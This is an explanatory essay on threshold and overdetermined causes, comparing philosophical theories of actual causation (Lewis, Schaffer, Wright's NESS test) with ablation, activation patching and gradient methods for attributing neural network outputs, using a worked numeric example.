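# Threshold causes and how perturbation-based attribution measures them

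## Threshold causes, actual causes and perturbations

A threshold cause is a factor that contributes to a total, where an effect occurs only if the total exceeds a fixed level. Suppose five people push a stalled car, and any three of them would be strong enough to move it. The car rolls, but it would also have rolled if any one of them had not pushed, because the other four would have been enough. Removing one person at a time therefore makes no difference in any of the five trials, even though the car moved only because people pushed it.

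The difficulty arises in both philosophy and research on artificial neural networks (programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units). Philosophers who analyse causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise have argued over such cases for decades. Neural network researchers encounter them when they change one part of a network, record how far the output moves, and treat that change as a measure of the part's importance. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, adopted the counterfactual theory of causation along with its weaknesses, and that interpretability methods therefore systematically miss redundant causes.

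### Contribution, margin and actual cause

*It's Not My Fault* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2005) includes a lethal version of the car case in a discussion of whether one person's leisure driving causes any of the harm of climate change. In *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, a set of University of Colorado course notes, five friends push a car with an innocent person inside off a cliff, when three would have been enough. No single pusher is necessary or sufficient for the death. If a cause must be necessary or sufficient, nobody caused the death, which is hard to accept.

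Sinnott-Armstrong did not accept it either. *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, another set of course notes, from the College of Charleston, describes a sixth person joining five who are already pushing a car. It reports his view that the sixth does cause harm, because she intends the harm and her act is unusual. The Sunday driver meets neither condition, so on his view she causes none. The notes also include the objection that someone who joined in for the exercise would still be a cause of the death. This looks right, because the newcomer's force reaches the car whatever she intends, though her intention may well bear on blame. A criterion of intention also does not help with valves, weights on a scale or artificial neurons.

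The arithmetic depends on the margin, which is the distance between the actual total and the threshold. If each pusher counts as one unit and the threshold is 2.5, at least three people are needed to move the car. Five pushers give a total of 5 and a margin of 2.5, so the car keeps moving if one or two of them leave but stops if a third does.

An actual cause, also called a singular or token cause, is something that brought about a particular event, rather than something that tends to bring about events of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes general claims, such as "smoking causes cancer", from claims about actual causation, such as "event c caused event e". Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, adds that claims about actual causation depend on how events played out. If Suzy throws a stone and breaks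 a window, her throw is an actual cause of the breakage, even though she might have missed and her friend Billy might have broken the window instead. People usually make these judgments after the fact, often to settle who is responsible or who pays.

There is no agreed definition of "actual cause". Hitchcock surveys the definitions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed, partly with Joseph Halpern, and concedes that neither these nor any later ones match people's judgments in every case. The term is therefore best used for the concept these definitions are meant to capture, rather than for whatever one of them classifies as a cause.

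### Structural equations and interventions

Both philosophers and computer scientists now state these questions with structural equations. Hitchcock's simplest model has two lines:

- ST = 1
- WB = ST

ST stands for Suzy's throw and WB for the window's breaking; each variable is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The first line records that Suzy throws. The second gives the value of WB for each value of ST, so the window breaks if she throws and stays whole if she does not. Unlike in an ordinary equation, the variable on the left depends on the one on the right and not the reverse, so the equation does not imply that changing whether the window breaks would change whether Suzy throws.

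An intervention is a change imposed on the model from outside. To find out what would have happened without the throw, we replace the line ST = 1 with ST = 0, leave the other line unchanged and compute WB. The result is WB = 0, so the window would not have broken without Suzy's throw. This relation is called but-for dependence, which means that the effect would not have occurred if the factor had been absent and all else had run its course. An intervention affects only what is downstream of it. Setting WB to 0 would leave ST at 1, because the throw does not depend on whether the window breaks. We can also intervene on several variables at once by replacing the line for each.

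The car fits the same format. Five lines each set one pusher to 1, and a sixth sets the car's motion to 1 if the five values add up to more than 2.5. Changing any one pusher's value to 0 lowers the sum to 4, so the car still moves, and its motion has no but-for dependence on any single pusher. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats this as a standard way for the but-for test to fail, describing cases in which intervening on any single candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged. Philosophers speak of overdetermination when the causes at work exceed what the effect needed, so that no single one was necessary.

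The equations correctly predict what would happen if one person left, but they do not identify the actual causes. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) points out that a model that gives the effect of every intervention still does not settle what counts as a cause in a particular instance. That requires a further definition, and the but-for test is the simplest candidate.

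### Components and perturbations

A neural network is a structural model that someone can run. It turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through many layers to produce an output. A component is a part of the network whose activation an experimenter can change, such as a neuron, an attention head (which carries information from one word position to another) or a learned feature (a pattern spread over many neurons). The activation is the number, or list of numbers, that the component produces on a given input. It changes with the input, while the network's trained parameters stay the same.

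Every activation in a neural network follows from earlier ones by a known formula, which is why Mueller calls a network a complete causal graph. With a few lines of code, we can overwrite one activation partway through a run and recompute everything after it, whereas nobody can rerun a historical event with one of its causes removed.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more factors, from a slight adjustment to complete removal. The measured influence of those factors is the resulting change in the outcome.

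The smallest is a nudge so slight that only calculus registers it. The gradient of the output with respect to a factor is the rate at which the output changes as the factor changes, starting from its actual value. (David Lewis, the philosopher behind the modern counterfactual theory, later proposed an account of causation as influence, in which small alterations of the cause also count.)

Removing one factor is a much larger perturbation. In a network this usually means ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. Activation patching instead replaces it with the same component's activation on a different input. In Mueller's example, the input is "The manager" and the correct next word is "is". The experimenter also runs the network on "The managers", copies one component's activation from that run into the first, and measures how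 far the output shifts towards "are".

These two ways of removing a factor can change a total by different amounts. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows this for an idealized network in which each component adds a term to a running sum. Deleting a component changes the sum by its whole term, while patching changes it by the difference between the term's values on the two inputs, which can be larger or smaller than the term itself.

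Finally, an experimenter can remove several factors together. The car keeps rolling without one pusher but not without three, so removing factors together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. It also takes much more work, because the number of possible groups grows very fast with the number of factors.

### The running example

Three inputs have the values a = 3, b = 2 and c = 2, and each is 0 when absent. The output is on if their sum exceeds 3.5. With all three present, the sum is 7, a margin of 3.5 above the threshold.

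Removing a leaves 4, and removing b or c leaves 5, so the output stays on if any one input is removed. Removing any two turns it off. No single input is necessary, and none is sufficient, since even a supplies only 3 on its own. This differs from the case of two stones that strike a window at the same moment, where either stone alone would have broken it. Hitchcock reports that most people call both throws causes of the breakage, though he allows that they may instead be parts of one joint cause. Similarly, a, b and c may be three causes or parts of one joint cause, but on either reading nothing else caused the output.

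Real networks rarely switch so abruptly, so a smooth version of the example is useful too:

output = sigmoid(4 × (sum − 3.5))

The sigmoid, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The factor 4 makes the rise fairly steep. The output is exactly 0.5 at the threshold.

| Perturbation | Sum afterwards | Hard threshold | Smooth output |
|---|---|---|---|
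| None | 7 | on | 0.999999 |
| Lower a by 0.01 | 6.99 | on | 0.999999 |
| Remove b, or remove c | 5 | on | 0.9975 |
| Remove a | 4 | on | 0.881 |
| Remove b and c | 3 | off | 0.119 |
| Remove a and one other | 2 | off | 0.0025 |

### The margin rule

With a hard threshold, a perturbation doesn't change the output if it moves the total by less than the margin. Here the output is on while the total exceeds 3.5, and the total is 7, so the margin is 3.5 and any smaller reduction leaves the output on.

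Khemais proves a version of this rule for his idealized network, where the sign of a score determines which of two answers the network gives. Deleting a set of components subtracts their contributions from the score, so a positive decision flips exactly when the amount removed exceeds the score. In the running example, the score would be 3 + 2 + 2 − 3.5 = 3.5. Removing a subtracts 3 and leaves the score at 0.5, so the decision doesn't change. Removing b and c subtracts 4, which brings the score to −0.5 and flips the decision.

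His proof assumes that deleting some terms leaves the others unchanged. He shows that this can fail in a real network, because ablating an attention head also changes the input to the next unit in the same layer, and hence what that unit adds. The margin rule still holds as long as "moves the total" covers every change that follows from the perturbation, including indirect ones. However, the removed component's own contribution is no longer a reliable measure of how far the total moves.

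Away from the threshold, the rule always applies to a gradient, because a gradient describes an arbitrarily small change, which is smaller than any margin. On a hard threshold, the gradient is therefore exactly zero for every input, whether the margin is 3.5 or 0.001. The rule applies to a removal whenever the factor's contribution is smaller than the margin, so the outcome of a removal test depends on the other factors as much as on the one being tested. If c had been absent from the start, the total would be 5 and the margin 1.5, and removing either a or b would turn the output off. Input a contributes 3 with or without c, but removing it changes the output only when c is absent.

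In the smooth version, the readings are small instead of zero. At a total of 7, the gradient is about 0.0000033 for each of the three inputs, even though a supplies more than b or c. At the threshold, the gradient is 1, roughly 300,000 times larger. Removing a single input gives a larger reading. The output falls by 0.119 without a, and by about 0.0025 without b or without c. But Mueller notes that researchers commonly pick an arbitrary effect size and discard every component below it. A cut-off of 0.01 would keep a in the explanation and drop b and c, even though removing b and c together lowers the output from almost 1 to 0.119.

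An experimenter can use the margin rule to know what to expect where a threshold exists and the total lies well beyond it, but not to estimate how many such places a network contains. Mueller grants that when several components work towards one effect, they usually add to it in measurable steps, which makes each of them discoverable. In 2024 he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of causes that simultaneously overdetermine an effect.

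Where one does exist, a low reading can come from either a real cause or an idle factor. Suppose the example has a fourth input, d = 5, that never enters the sum. On the hard threshold, removing either a or d alone leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are zero. Yet a contributed 3 of the 7 units and d contributed none. This difference shows up in the output only when another input is also removed. With b already removed, removing a turns the output off, while removing d leaves it on.

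## Influence as response to small changes

In the running example, removing one input at a time cannot distinguish a, which supplied 3 of the 7 units, from the idle d. An alternative is to adjust an input instead of removing it and look for any change in what follows. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2000) builds a theory of actual causation on this idea.

Lewis didn't build his theory of influence for threshold causes. He speaks of redundant causation when two potential causes are both present and either alone would have been followed by the effect. Where both have an equal claim to be the cause, he thinks it unclear whether to call each of them a cause or only the combination, and he sets such cases aside as poor tests of a theory. Five people pushing a car have equal claims too. Lewis was interested in lopsided cases, where one candidate was plainly the cause and the other was a backup.

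### Why Lewis gave up simple dependence

In Lewis's original theory, one event causes another if a chain of but-for dependences links them. This handles many cases in which a backup would have produced the same effect. In an example that Lewis takes from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do so unprompted, and leaves him alone. If she had read anything else, she would have taken control and produced the same behaviour. Jones's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on his initial brain state. But it does depend on the situation a little later, when she has left him alone and can no longer intervene, and that situation depends on his initial brain state. These two dependences form a chain, so the initial state is a cause of the behaviour.

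Late preemption has no such intermediate step. When two people throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first, only the shattering itself stops the other rock from breaking the bottle. If the first rock had been stopped at any earlier stage, the bottle would still have broken.

One repair is to say that the bottle would have broken a moment later, but that this would have been a different breaking. This treats the effect as fragile, meaning that a slight change in its time or manner makes it a different event. Sometimes that is right. If the outlaw Ned Kelly had not been hanged, he would eventually have died a different death. Usually, though, people allow that an event could have happened later or somewhat differently. In *Causation as Influence*, the longer version of his lectures, Lewis (2004) mentions that he postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling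 it, because he wanted that very talk to take place. Treating effects as fragile also counts far too many things as causes. If a full stomach slows a poison, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of the death. Any distant planet whose gravity affects the details of the death also becomes a cause.

Removal can also be the wrong test when nothing interrupts the backup, as in cases Lewis calls trumping. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had kept silent. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. We can therefore tell which order the soldiers were following by changing each one, but not by removing it.

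### Alterations and influence

Lewis's definition uses the notion of an alteration. An alteration of an event is either a very fragile version of that event or a very fragile alternative that resembles it. The term saves him from having to decide how much change turns one event into another. His test for whether C influences E then runs as follows:

- C and E are distinct events that both actually occurred.
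- Take a substantial range of alterations of C, namely C1, C2 and so on. The range includes C as it actually was, and its members are "not-too-distant" from that.
- For each one, work out which alteration of E would have followed: E1 after C1, E2 after C2.
- C influences E if at least some of these alterations of E differ from each other.

Whether, when and how the effect occurs may depend on whether, when and how the cause occurs. C causes E if a chain of influence leads from C to E, through any number of steps.

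The longer version describes someone who finds a complicated machine and wants to know which parts connect to which, so they wiggle one part at a time and watch what else moves. Nobody can alter a past event, but anyone who knew what would have happened under each alteration could run the same test in thought. An experimenter can actually run this test on a neural network.

Influence comes in degrees. It depends on how many alterations of the cause there are, how far they are from what actually happened, and how much the resulting alterations of the effect differ. Lewis says we can ignore the distant planet because its effect on the rock is tiny compared with the difference that changing the throw would make. If a supposed backup makes about as much difference as the main candidate, Lewis counts both as joint causes.

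### Thresholds under small changes

A gun fires once its trigger has moved past a certain point. Pulling the trigger a little harder doesn't change the shot, but pulling it slightly later makes the shot slightly later, and not pulling it means there is no shot. Lewis counts even this on-or-off pattern as influence, so an ordinary trigger passes his test. It passes because the shot depends on when the trigger is pulled and on whether it is pulled at all, and a backup can remove both dependencies.

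The running example has no timing at all, only sizes. Suppose we vary a, whose actual value is 3, over wider and wider ranges:

| Values of a considered | Output with b and c present | Output with c absent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 to 3.1 | always on | always on |
| 2 to 4 | always on | always on |
| 0 to 3 | always on | off at 1.5 and below |
| −1 to 3 | off at −0.5 and below | off at 1.5 and below |

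When c is absent, whether a counts as an influence on the output depends entirely on the range of alterations chosen. Lewis allows the alterations to include complete removal of the cause but doesn't require it. An investigator following his definition will therefore find that a influences the output if the range includes removal, but not if it stays between 2 and 4.

When c is present, even removing a leaves the output on, because a contributes less than the margin. To turn the output off, a would have to be −0.5 or less, which means opposing the other inputs. In the car example, the person would have to pull the car back instead of just ceasing to push, and it is hard to call that a not-too-distant alteration of pushing.

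Lewis leaves the limit on relevant alterations vague. He describes a fielder who catches a ball heading towards a window, with a high, thick wall between them. The catch affects the window only in alterations where the ball would have cleared the wall or smashed through it. He writes that we may or may not be in a mood to think these alterations relevant, and our verdict on the catch changes accordingly. That may accurately describe how people talk, but it gives little help to someone who needs to score a component.

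### The chain through the sum

The theory can also trace influence through a chain, from a to the sum and from the sum to the output. Every change in a changes the sum, so a influences the sum. The sum influences the output, provided that a sum of 3.5 or less is not too distant from 7. If so, a is a cause of the output even though no value of a between 0 and 3 would have turned the output off. The idle input d never affects the sum, so it does not count as a cause through this chain. The theory thus distinguishes a from d, which removing one input at a time could not do.

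Lewis anticipates this pattern. He points out that many alterations of a cause may lead to the same alteration of the effect, which he calls funnelling. When funnelling occurs, C can influence D and D can influence E without C influencing E directly. Here, varying a between 0 and 3 moves the sum between 4 and 7, but the output changes only at sums of 3.5 or less, so it stays the same.

Lewis requires the events in the chain to be distinct, which for him rules out overlap. A network easily meets this requirement because it computes the sum as a separate quantity, later than the inputs. But the total push on a car may be nothing more than the five pushes taken together, in which case there is no separate middle step.

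The chain also doesn't account for the direction of a contribution. Suppose we add an input e = −1. The sum drops to 6, and the output stays on. Since e influences the sum, it counts as a cause of the output's being on under the chain, even though it worked against that result. Lewis accepts verdicts of this kind. In one of his examples, a dog bites off a bomber's right forefinger, and the bomber sets off the bomb with his left hand. The bite led him to use his left hand, which led to the explosion, so Lewis concludes that the bite was a cause. Someone trying to find out which components supported an output would want to separate a from e, which the chain alone doesn't do.

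### Causes without influence, and influence without causing

Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, uses a single story to argue that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Pam is in a room with one button, and Bob is in another room with a vast switchboard. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and Vic, who is covered in electrodes, is electrocuted.

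Pam caused this, but her influence is small, since it makes no difference whether she uses a finger, a thumb or her nose. Schaffer then removes most of her remaining influence by supposing that Bob would have stepped in if Pam had been a millisecond late, and that her button would not have worked any earlier. Only one millisecond of timing then depends on her pressing it. A dog whose bark startles a sniper into firing a millisecond early has just as much influence on the victim's death. In a version with magic spells, Schaffer reduces Pam's influence to zero.

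The current in Pam's wire might supply a chain of stepwise influence. Schaffer replies that the same treatment works on every intermediate stage if any change to the current would break Pam's circuit and let Bob's take over a millisecond later. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, still considers a counterexample by Ned Hall the better argument, because Hall's case lacks the stepwise influence that would let Lewis's theory reach the right verdict.

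The threshold example needs no mechanism that activates inputs b and c when a fails, because both are already present and together are enough to reach the threshold.

Bob's case presents the reverse problem. He only watched, but he could have strengthened, weakened or redirected the shock, so changing what he did would have made a large difference. A defender of Lewis could say that operating a switchboard is too distant from watching. Schaffer answers that doing nothing must count as close to pressing a button, or we could not consider Pam's not pressing hers, so pressing a button should also count as close to doing nothing in Bob's case. We can also replace the switches with motion detectors, so that Bob could alter the shock just by sticking out his tongue.

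The defender could instead accept that Bob's watching is a cause. Schaffer thinks this would ruin the theory's usefulness elsewhere. Suppose Bob is at the controls of an experiment, and a man in the laboratory has a hallucination that happens to match the laboratory exactly, including Bob. Bob could easily change the hallucination, so by this standard his presence would cause it, and we would have to say that the man sees him.

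A network can have an input that, like Bob, could have prevented the outcome but didn't. Suppose the network multiplies an input f by −10 before adding it to the sum, and f is 0. It adds nothing to the total of 7, but raising it to 1 would lower the total to −3 and turn the output off. The wiggling test therefore ranks f above a, b and c. This doesn't quite refute Lewis, because absences can be causes. Schaffer agrees that Bob's failure to flip a switch that would have stopped Pam could be a cause, and insists only that this failure is a different event from watching. With f, the zero is itself the failure to intervene. Even so, a list that puts f first shows what could have stopped the output rather than what produced it.

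Schaffer suggests that counterfactual theories leave out a physical connection from cause to effect, which he calls effluence. A process leads from Pam's hand to Vic, but none leads from Bob's. In the running example, a, b and c feed into the sum, but d does not.

### Two marksmen

Critics have also looked for a cause without influence in a case that involves no magic or watchful backup. Ann and Ben fire identical small lead balls at a jar. Ben aims straight at it, and Ann aims so that her ball will ricochet twice on the way. The balls collide in mid-air and exactly exchange trajectories, so Ann's ball breaks the jar and Ben's flies off. Ann's shot was a cause of the breakage. But if she had fired a moment earlier, or a degree to the left, the balls would have missed each other, and Ben's would have broken the jar at the same time and in the same way.

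The philosopher who devised this case concludes that "C was a cause of E" and "C influenced E" describe different relations. He adds that whether C caused E depends heavily on what counts as the same event E, the question Lewis hoped to avoid.

A defender of Lewis replies that we can alter more than timing and aim. If we change the mass or shape of Ann's ball just before the collision, the balls still collide, but the collision and the shattering both happen differently. If we change the ball's surface or electric charge at the moment of firing, that difference persists through the collision. Either way, a chain of influence leads from Ann's shot to the jar.

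This reply to the original case seems right to me only in the sense that a real lead ball has more than enough properties.

A critic can change the example so that the balls destroy any ball unlike themselves, and then neither change reaches the effect. An activation in a network is often a single number, so it has no surface or charge to alter. For a threshold cause, the only remaining chain of influence runs through the sum.

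A later criticism is that, even if the defence works, it makes Ann's shot too weak a cause. Changes in the timing, direction, mass and shape of Ben's shot all affect the shattering. Ann's shot affects the jar only through chains in which one link transmits fewer kinds of change. If a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, Ann's shot is less of a cause than Ben's. Yet the two shots explain the broken jar equally well, and a judge would probably hold Ann and Ben equally liable.

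The weakest-link assumption has some support. Suppose a recruit presses a button that signals a gunman to shoot a prisoner, and a colonel would have shot the prisoner at the same moment otherwise. Giving the gunman a choice of rifles that kill differently increases the gunman's influence on the death, but it doesn't make the recruit any more of a cause. In the running example, a gets a low rating under this assumption because the sum's link to the output transmits only on or off, even though a's link to the sum is strong. The rating reflects the threshold and has little to do with how much a contributed.

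A defender of Lewis could deny that causation has degrees and require only some minimum of influence. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue against this in *Degrees of Token Causality*, citing a large psychological literature to show that people think about particular causes in degrees. A fixed minimum would also be hard to choose, since Pam has almost no influence and Bob has plenty.

### Switches and dials

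Influence may measure something worth knowing, even if it is not causation. A light switch and a dimmer both cause a room to be lit, but the dimmer gives finer control because it has many positions, each with its own brightness, while the switch has only two. The philosopher James Woodward calls a cause specific to its effect when it works more like the dimmer, so that many different states of the cause lead to different states of the effect.

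Biologists similarly distinguish between instructive and permissive causes. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, considers cases in which the presence of a protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. The process is complex, but the protein acts as a simple switch. Biologists say that it merely permits the process, but they still count it as a cause.

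Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, turn this notion into a number with the help of information theory. The number of bits that a cause carries about an effect is the average reduction in uncertainty about the effect when someone learns how the cause was set. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely outcomes. In symbols:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

A is the setting of the cause and O is the outcome. H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the setting is known, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, and H(O | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once it is known.

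Suppose an experimenter sets a to 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. With b and c present, the sum is 4, 5, 6 or 7. The output is always on, so a carries 0 bits about it. With b absent, the sum is 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the output is off for the lower two values and on for the higher two. Each outcome is equally likely and a determines which occurs, so a carries 1 bit about the output. In both cases a carries 2 bits about the sum, because each of its four values gives a different sum. The threshold discards one of those bits when b is absent and both when b is present.

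The result also depends on how often the experimenter chooses each setting. Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. With b absent, suppose that a is 3 in 97% of trials and takes each of its other values in 1%. The output is then off in only 2% of trials, and a carries about 0.14 bits. If the experimenter uses only 2 and 3, a carries 0 bits. An explicit distribution improves on Lewis's vague "not-too-distant" range, but the experimenter still has to choose it.

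The state of the other inputs also matters. If a again takes its four values equally often, and b is independently present in half of the trials, a carries about 0.31 bits on average to someone who doesn't know whether b is present. This average covers trials with and without b, so it doesn't show whether a mattered on a particular occasion when b was present.

In biology, the measure is used mainly to compare kinds of causes, for instance to test whether genes are more specific than other mechanisms in the cell. Griffiths and colleagues found several obstacles to such comparisons in developmental processes, but Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, argues that these obstacles can be overcome. Both sides can accept that a switch-like cause is a cause.

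With b and c in place, a carries 0 bits of information about the output, even though it contributed 3 of the 7 units. Zero is the correct answer for someone who wants to control the output by setting a between 0 and 3, because no such setting would turn the output off, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what brought the output about.

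## Dependence on the presence of a cause, and overdetermination

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis's 1973 theory, which preceded his theory of influence, counts an event c as a cause of an event e if e would not have occurred without c. A chain of such but-for dependences linking c to e also makes c a cause of e.

Lewis defined dependence by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. An event e depends on an event c if some world with neither event is more like ours than any world with e but without c. In the closest worlds without c, the past matches ours until just before c, when a small breach of the laws of nature removes c, and then the usual laws apply again. An intervention on a structural model works similarly. For dependence to count as causation, the two events must not overlap, and neither may imply the other. You can't say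 "hello" loudly without saying "hello", but saying it doesn't cause you to say it loudly.

It isn't always clear what would have happened in the absence of a cause. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, ask what a driver would have done if he had not been going ten miles over the speed limit. He might have driven more slowly or been playing golf. Lawyers usually change only the condition at issue and keep the rest the same. In the running example, an absent input is 0 by stipulation, so the question doesn't arise.

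### Fires, stones, votes and pollution

Two fires start separately, merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. By the but-for test, neither fire was a cause, because the other would have burned the house anyway. Wright and Puppe object that this contradicts common sense and court decisions, which treat both fires as causes. Clear examples are harder to find in practice. American lawyers often cite a 1920 Minnesota case, *Anderson*, as an example of two sufficient fires, but the court didn't require proof that either fire was sufficient. It asked only whether the defendant's fire was a "substantial factor".

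The case of two stones that strike a window at the same moment has the same structure. Neither throw passes the but-for test, though Hitchcock reports that most people call both throws causes. The test's result is even harder to accept here than with the fires, because the stones never merge and we can follow each one to the glass.

Suppose that eleven committee members all vote for a motion that needs six votes. If any one of them had stayed at home, the motion would still have passed 10–0, so no vote passes the but-for test. Unlike a fire, a single vote couldn't have produced the result alone. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, describe the contrasting case of a one-vote win, in which the winning votes are jointly sufficient and each is necessary. Such votes are pivotal, meaning that changing any one would change the outcome. In a 6–5 vote, all six votes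 in favor therefore pass the test, but if one opponent changes sides and makes it 7–4, none of the seven do. It would be odd if winning over one more person stopped the original six votes from being causes.

People agree less about votes than about fires. *How Your Vote Determines a Winner* (Berker, 2025), a draft paper, describes a common argument that a vote plays no role unless it decides the election. But if no vote played a role in an 11–0 result, it is hard to explain how the motion passed.

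Wright (1985) applies the same structure to physical harm in *Causation in Tort Law*. Seven defendants each discharge one unit of pollution, and five units are necessary and sufficient for the injury. Wikisum's *Wright*, a set of student notes on the article, explains that each defendant can truthfully claim their unit was neither necessary nor sufficient. Under the but-for test, then, no defendant caused the injury. Wright and Puppe think almost everyone would call each contributor in such cases a cause. They also deny that such cases are rare, citing a New York pollution case from 1904 and a German case about votes from 1990.

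Courts have not been consistent, however. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required but-for causation, though it hinted at possible exceptions. *Paroline v. United States*, from the same year, concerned a victim harmed by the many people who possessed images of her abuse. The Court called alternatives to the but-for test a kind of legal fiction. According to Wright and Puppe, it then relied on one to find that each person's possession was a cause of the harm.

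### Three structures behind the same zero

Removing one factor doesn't change the outcome in any of these cases. Either fire or either stone is enough on its own, while the vote and pollution cases need several contributions and have more than enough.

In cases of preemption, an effect also doesn't depend on its cause. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, two assassins take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds back. The death doesn't depend on A's shot, because B would have fired if A had not. It doesn't depend on B's taking aim either, but only A's shot caused it. Lewis's chains give the right answer here, as they do for Frankfurt's neuroscientist, because the death depends on A's bullet being in flight, which in turn depends on A's shot.

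| Case | Factors present | Enough for the effect | Fewest removals that prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging fires | 2 | either one | 2 |
| Simultaneous stones | 2 | either one | 2 |
| Assassin and backup | 2 | either one | 2 |
| 11–0 vote, six needed | 11 | any six | 6 |
| Seven polluters, five units needed | 7 | any five | 3 |
| Running example | 3 | any two | 2 |

The assassins have the same numbers as the fires, so counting removals can't distinguish two causes from a cause and its backup. We can distinguish them by checking whether the other factors change after a removal. If we remove one fire, the other burns as before, but if we remove A's shot, B shoots, which he didn't actually do. In the running example, b and c keep the value 2 when we remove a, so neither is a backup.

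The vote and the pollution are the characteristic threshold cases. Suppose there are n equal factors, all present, and the effect needs k of them. If k is 1, each factor is sufficient alone. If k equals n, each is necessary and the but-for test works. For every value in between, no factor is necessary or sufficient. With eleven voters, this is true for nine of the eleven possible values of k. When the contributions differ in size, a factor is neither necessary nor sufficient if its contribution is no larger than the threshold, so it can't produce the effect alone, and smaller than the margin, so the effect survives its removal. Input a meets both conditions because it contributes 3, and the threshold and the margin are both 3.5.

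Timing can turn a threshold case into preemption. If the injury happens as soon as the fifth unit of pollution arrives, the sixth and seventh come too late to contribute to it. The Wikisum notes raise the same problem about voters on the American West Coast, who may still be voting after one presidential candidate has won enough votes elsewhere. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, where the three inputs are all summed at once.

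### Removing several at once

Removing factors in groups gives the expected answer for the fires, but it can also count an idle factor as a cause. Under a formula used in German law, each of several conditions is a cause if the effect would still occur if we removed any one of them alone, but not if we removed all of them together. In the running example, the output stays on if we remove a, b or the idle d separately, and goes off if we remove all three, so the formula counts d as a cause.

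Wright and Puppe raise this problem in general terms, along with a second one about preemption. The dictator would have survived if neither assassin had acted, so the formula counts B as a cause as well as A. Considering only the smallest groups that prevent the effect would exclude d but not B, because A and B already form such a group.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

We can instead start with the conditions that were sufficient for the effect. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued that causal laws connect an effect with a minimally sufficient set of conditions, which together guarantee the effect and none of which is redundant. The philosopher John Mackie later called each member of such a set an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. For example, a fire alone is insufficient to burn a house because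 it also needs oxygen and fuel. The three together are sufficient, and the fire is a non-redundant part of that set. The set is unnecessary because another fire could have burned the house.

Mackie used this idea to describe causal laws, but Wright and Puppe point out that he still required but-for dependence for particular events. The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré had already applied the weaker requirement to particular events in 1959. Puppe in Germany and Wright in the United States developed it further, independently, in the 1980s. Wright's version is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition was a cause of an effect if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect, and the rest of the set would not have been sufficient without it.

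"Necessary" is weaker here than in the but-for test. A condition must belong to some sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without it, but the effect may still have been certain to occur without the condition on this occasion. In the pollution case, any defendant's unit and four others form a sufficient set, and any four of those five are insufficient. This is true even though two other units are present.

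For the running example, we can check every combination of inputs:

- a alone supplies 3, and b or c alone supplies 2, so no single input is sufficient.
- a and b supply 5, a and c supply 5, and b and c supply 4, so every pair is sufficient.
- All three supply 7, which is sufficient, but any one of them is redundant.

The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the three pairs. Each input belongs to two of them, so a, b and c are all causes under NESS. The idle input d is not a cause under NESS, because any sufficient set that contains d remains sufficient without it.

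NESS also improves on Lewis's chain of influence, which counted the opposing input e = −1 as a cause of the output's being on. Taking e out of a sufficient set never makes the set insufficient, so e isn't a cause under NESS. But e still affects which sets are sufficient, because Wright and Puppe require that actual conditions outside the set did not prevent it from working. With e present, b and c together reach only 3, so they are no longer sufficient as a pair. Each is still a cause because it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair with a.

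The input f would have turned the output off if it had been 1. A pair such as a and b is therefore sufficient only if f is 0, so the full set has to include f's being 0, and that absence counts as a cause. Mill accepted such absences as conditions but distinguished them from the conditions that produce an effect. We could follow him and list f separately from a, b and c.

Some critics object that choosing a and b as the set means pretending that c was absent. Wright and Puppe reply that leaving c out of the set doesn't require supposing that c was absent, since the question is whether a and b were enough, which they were.

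### Unequal contributions

The test has more trouble when one contribution is large enough by itself. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Jane's dose is redundant alongside Julie's and insufficient without it, so under NESS Jane is not a cause of Bob's death. The result is the same if she gives him 99% of a lethal dose, although few people would say she had nothing to do with his death. Dyrkolbotn doubts that anyone could draw a principled line between 1% and 99%, and suggests counting anything that contributed to the outcome as a cause.

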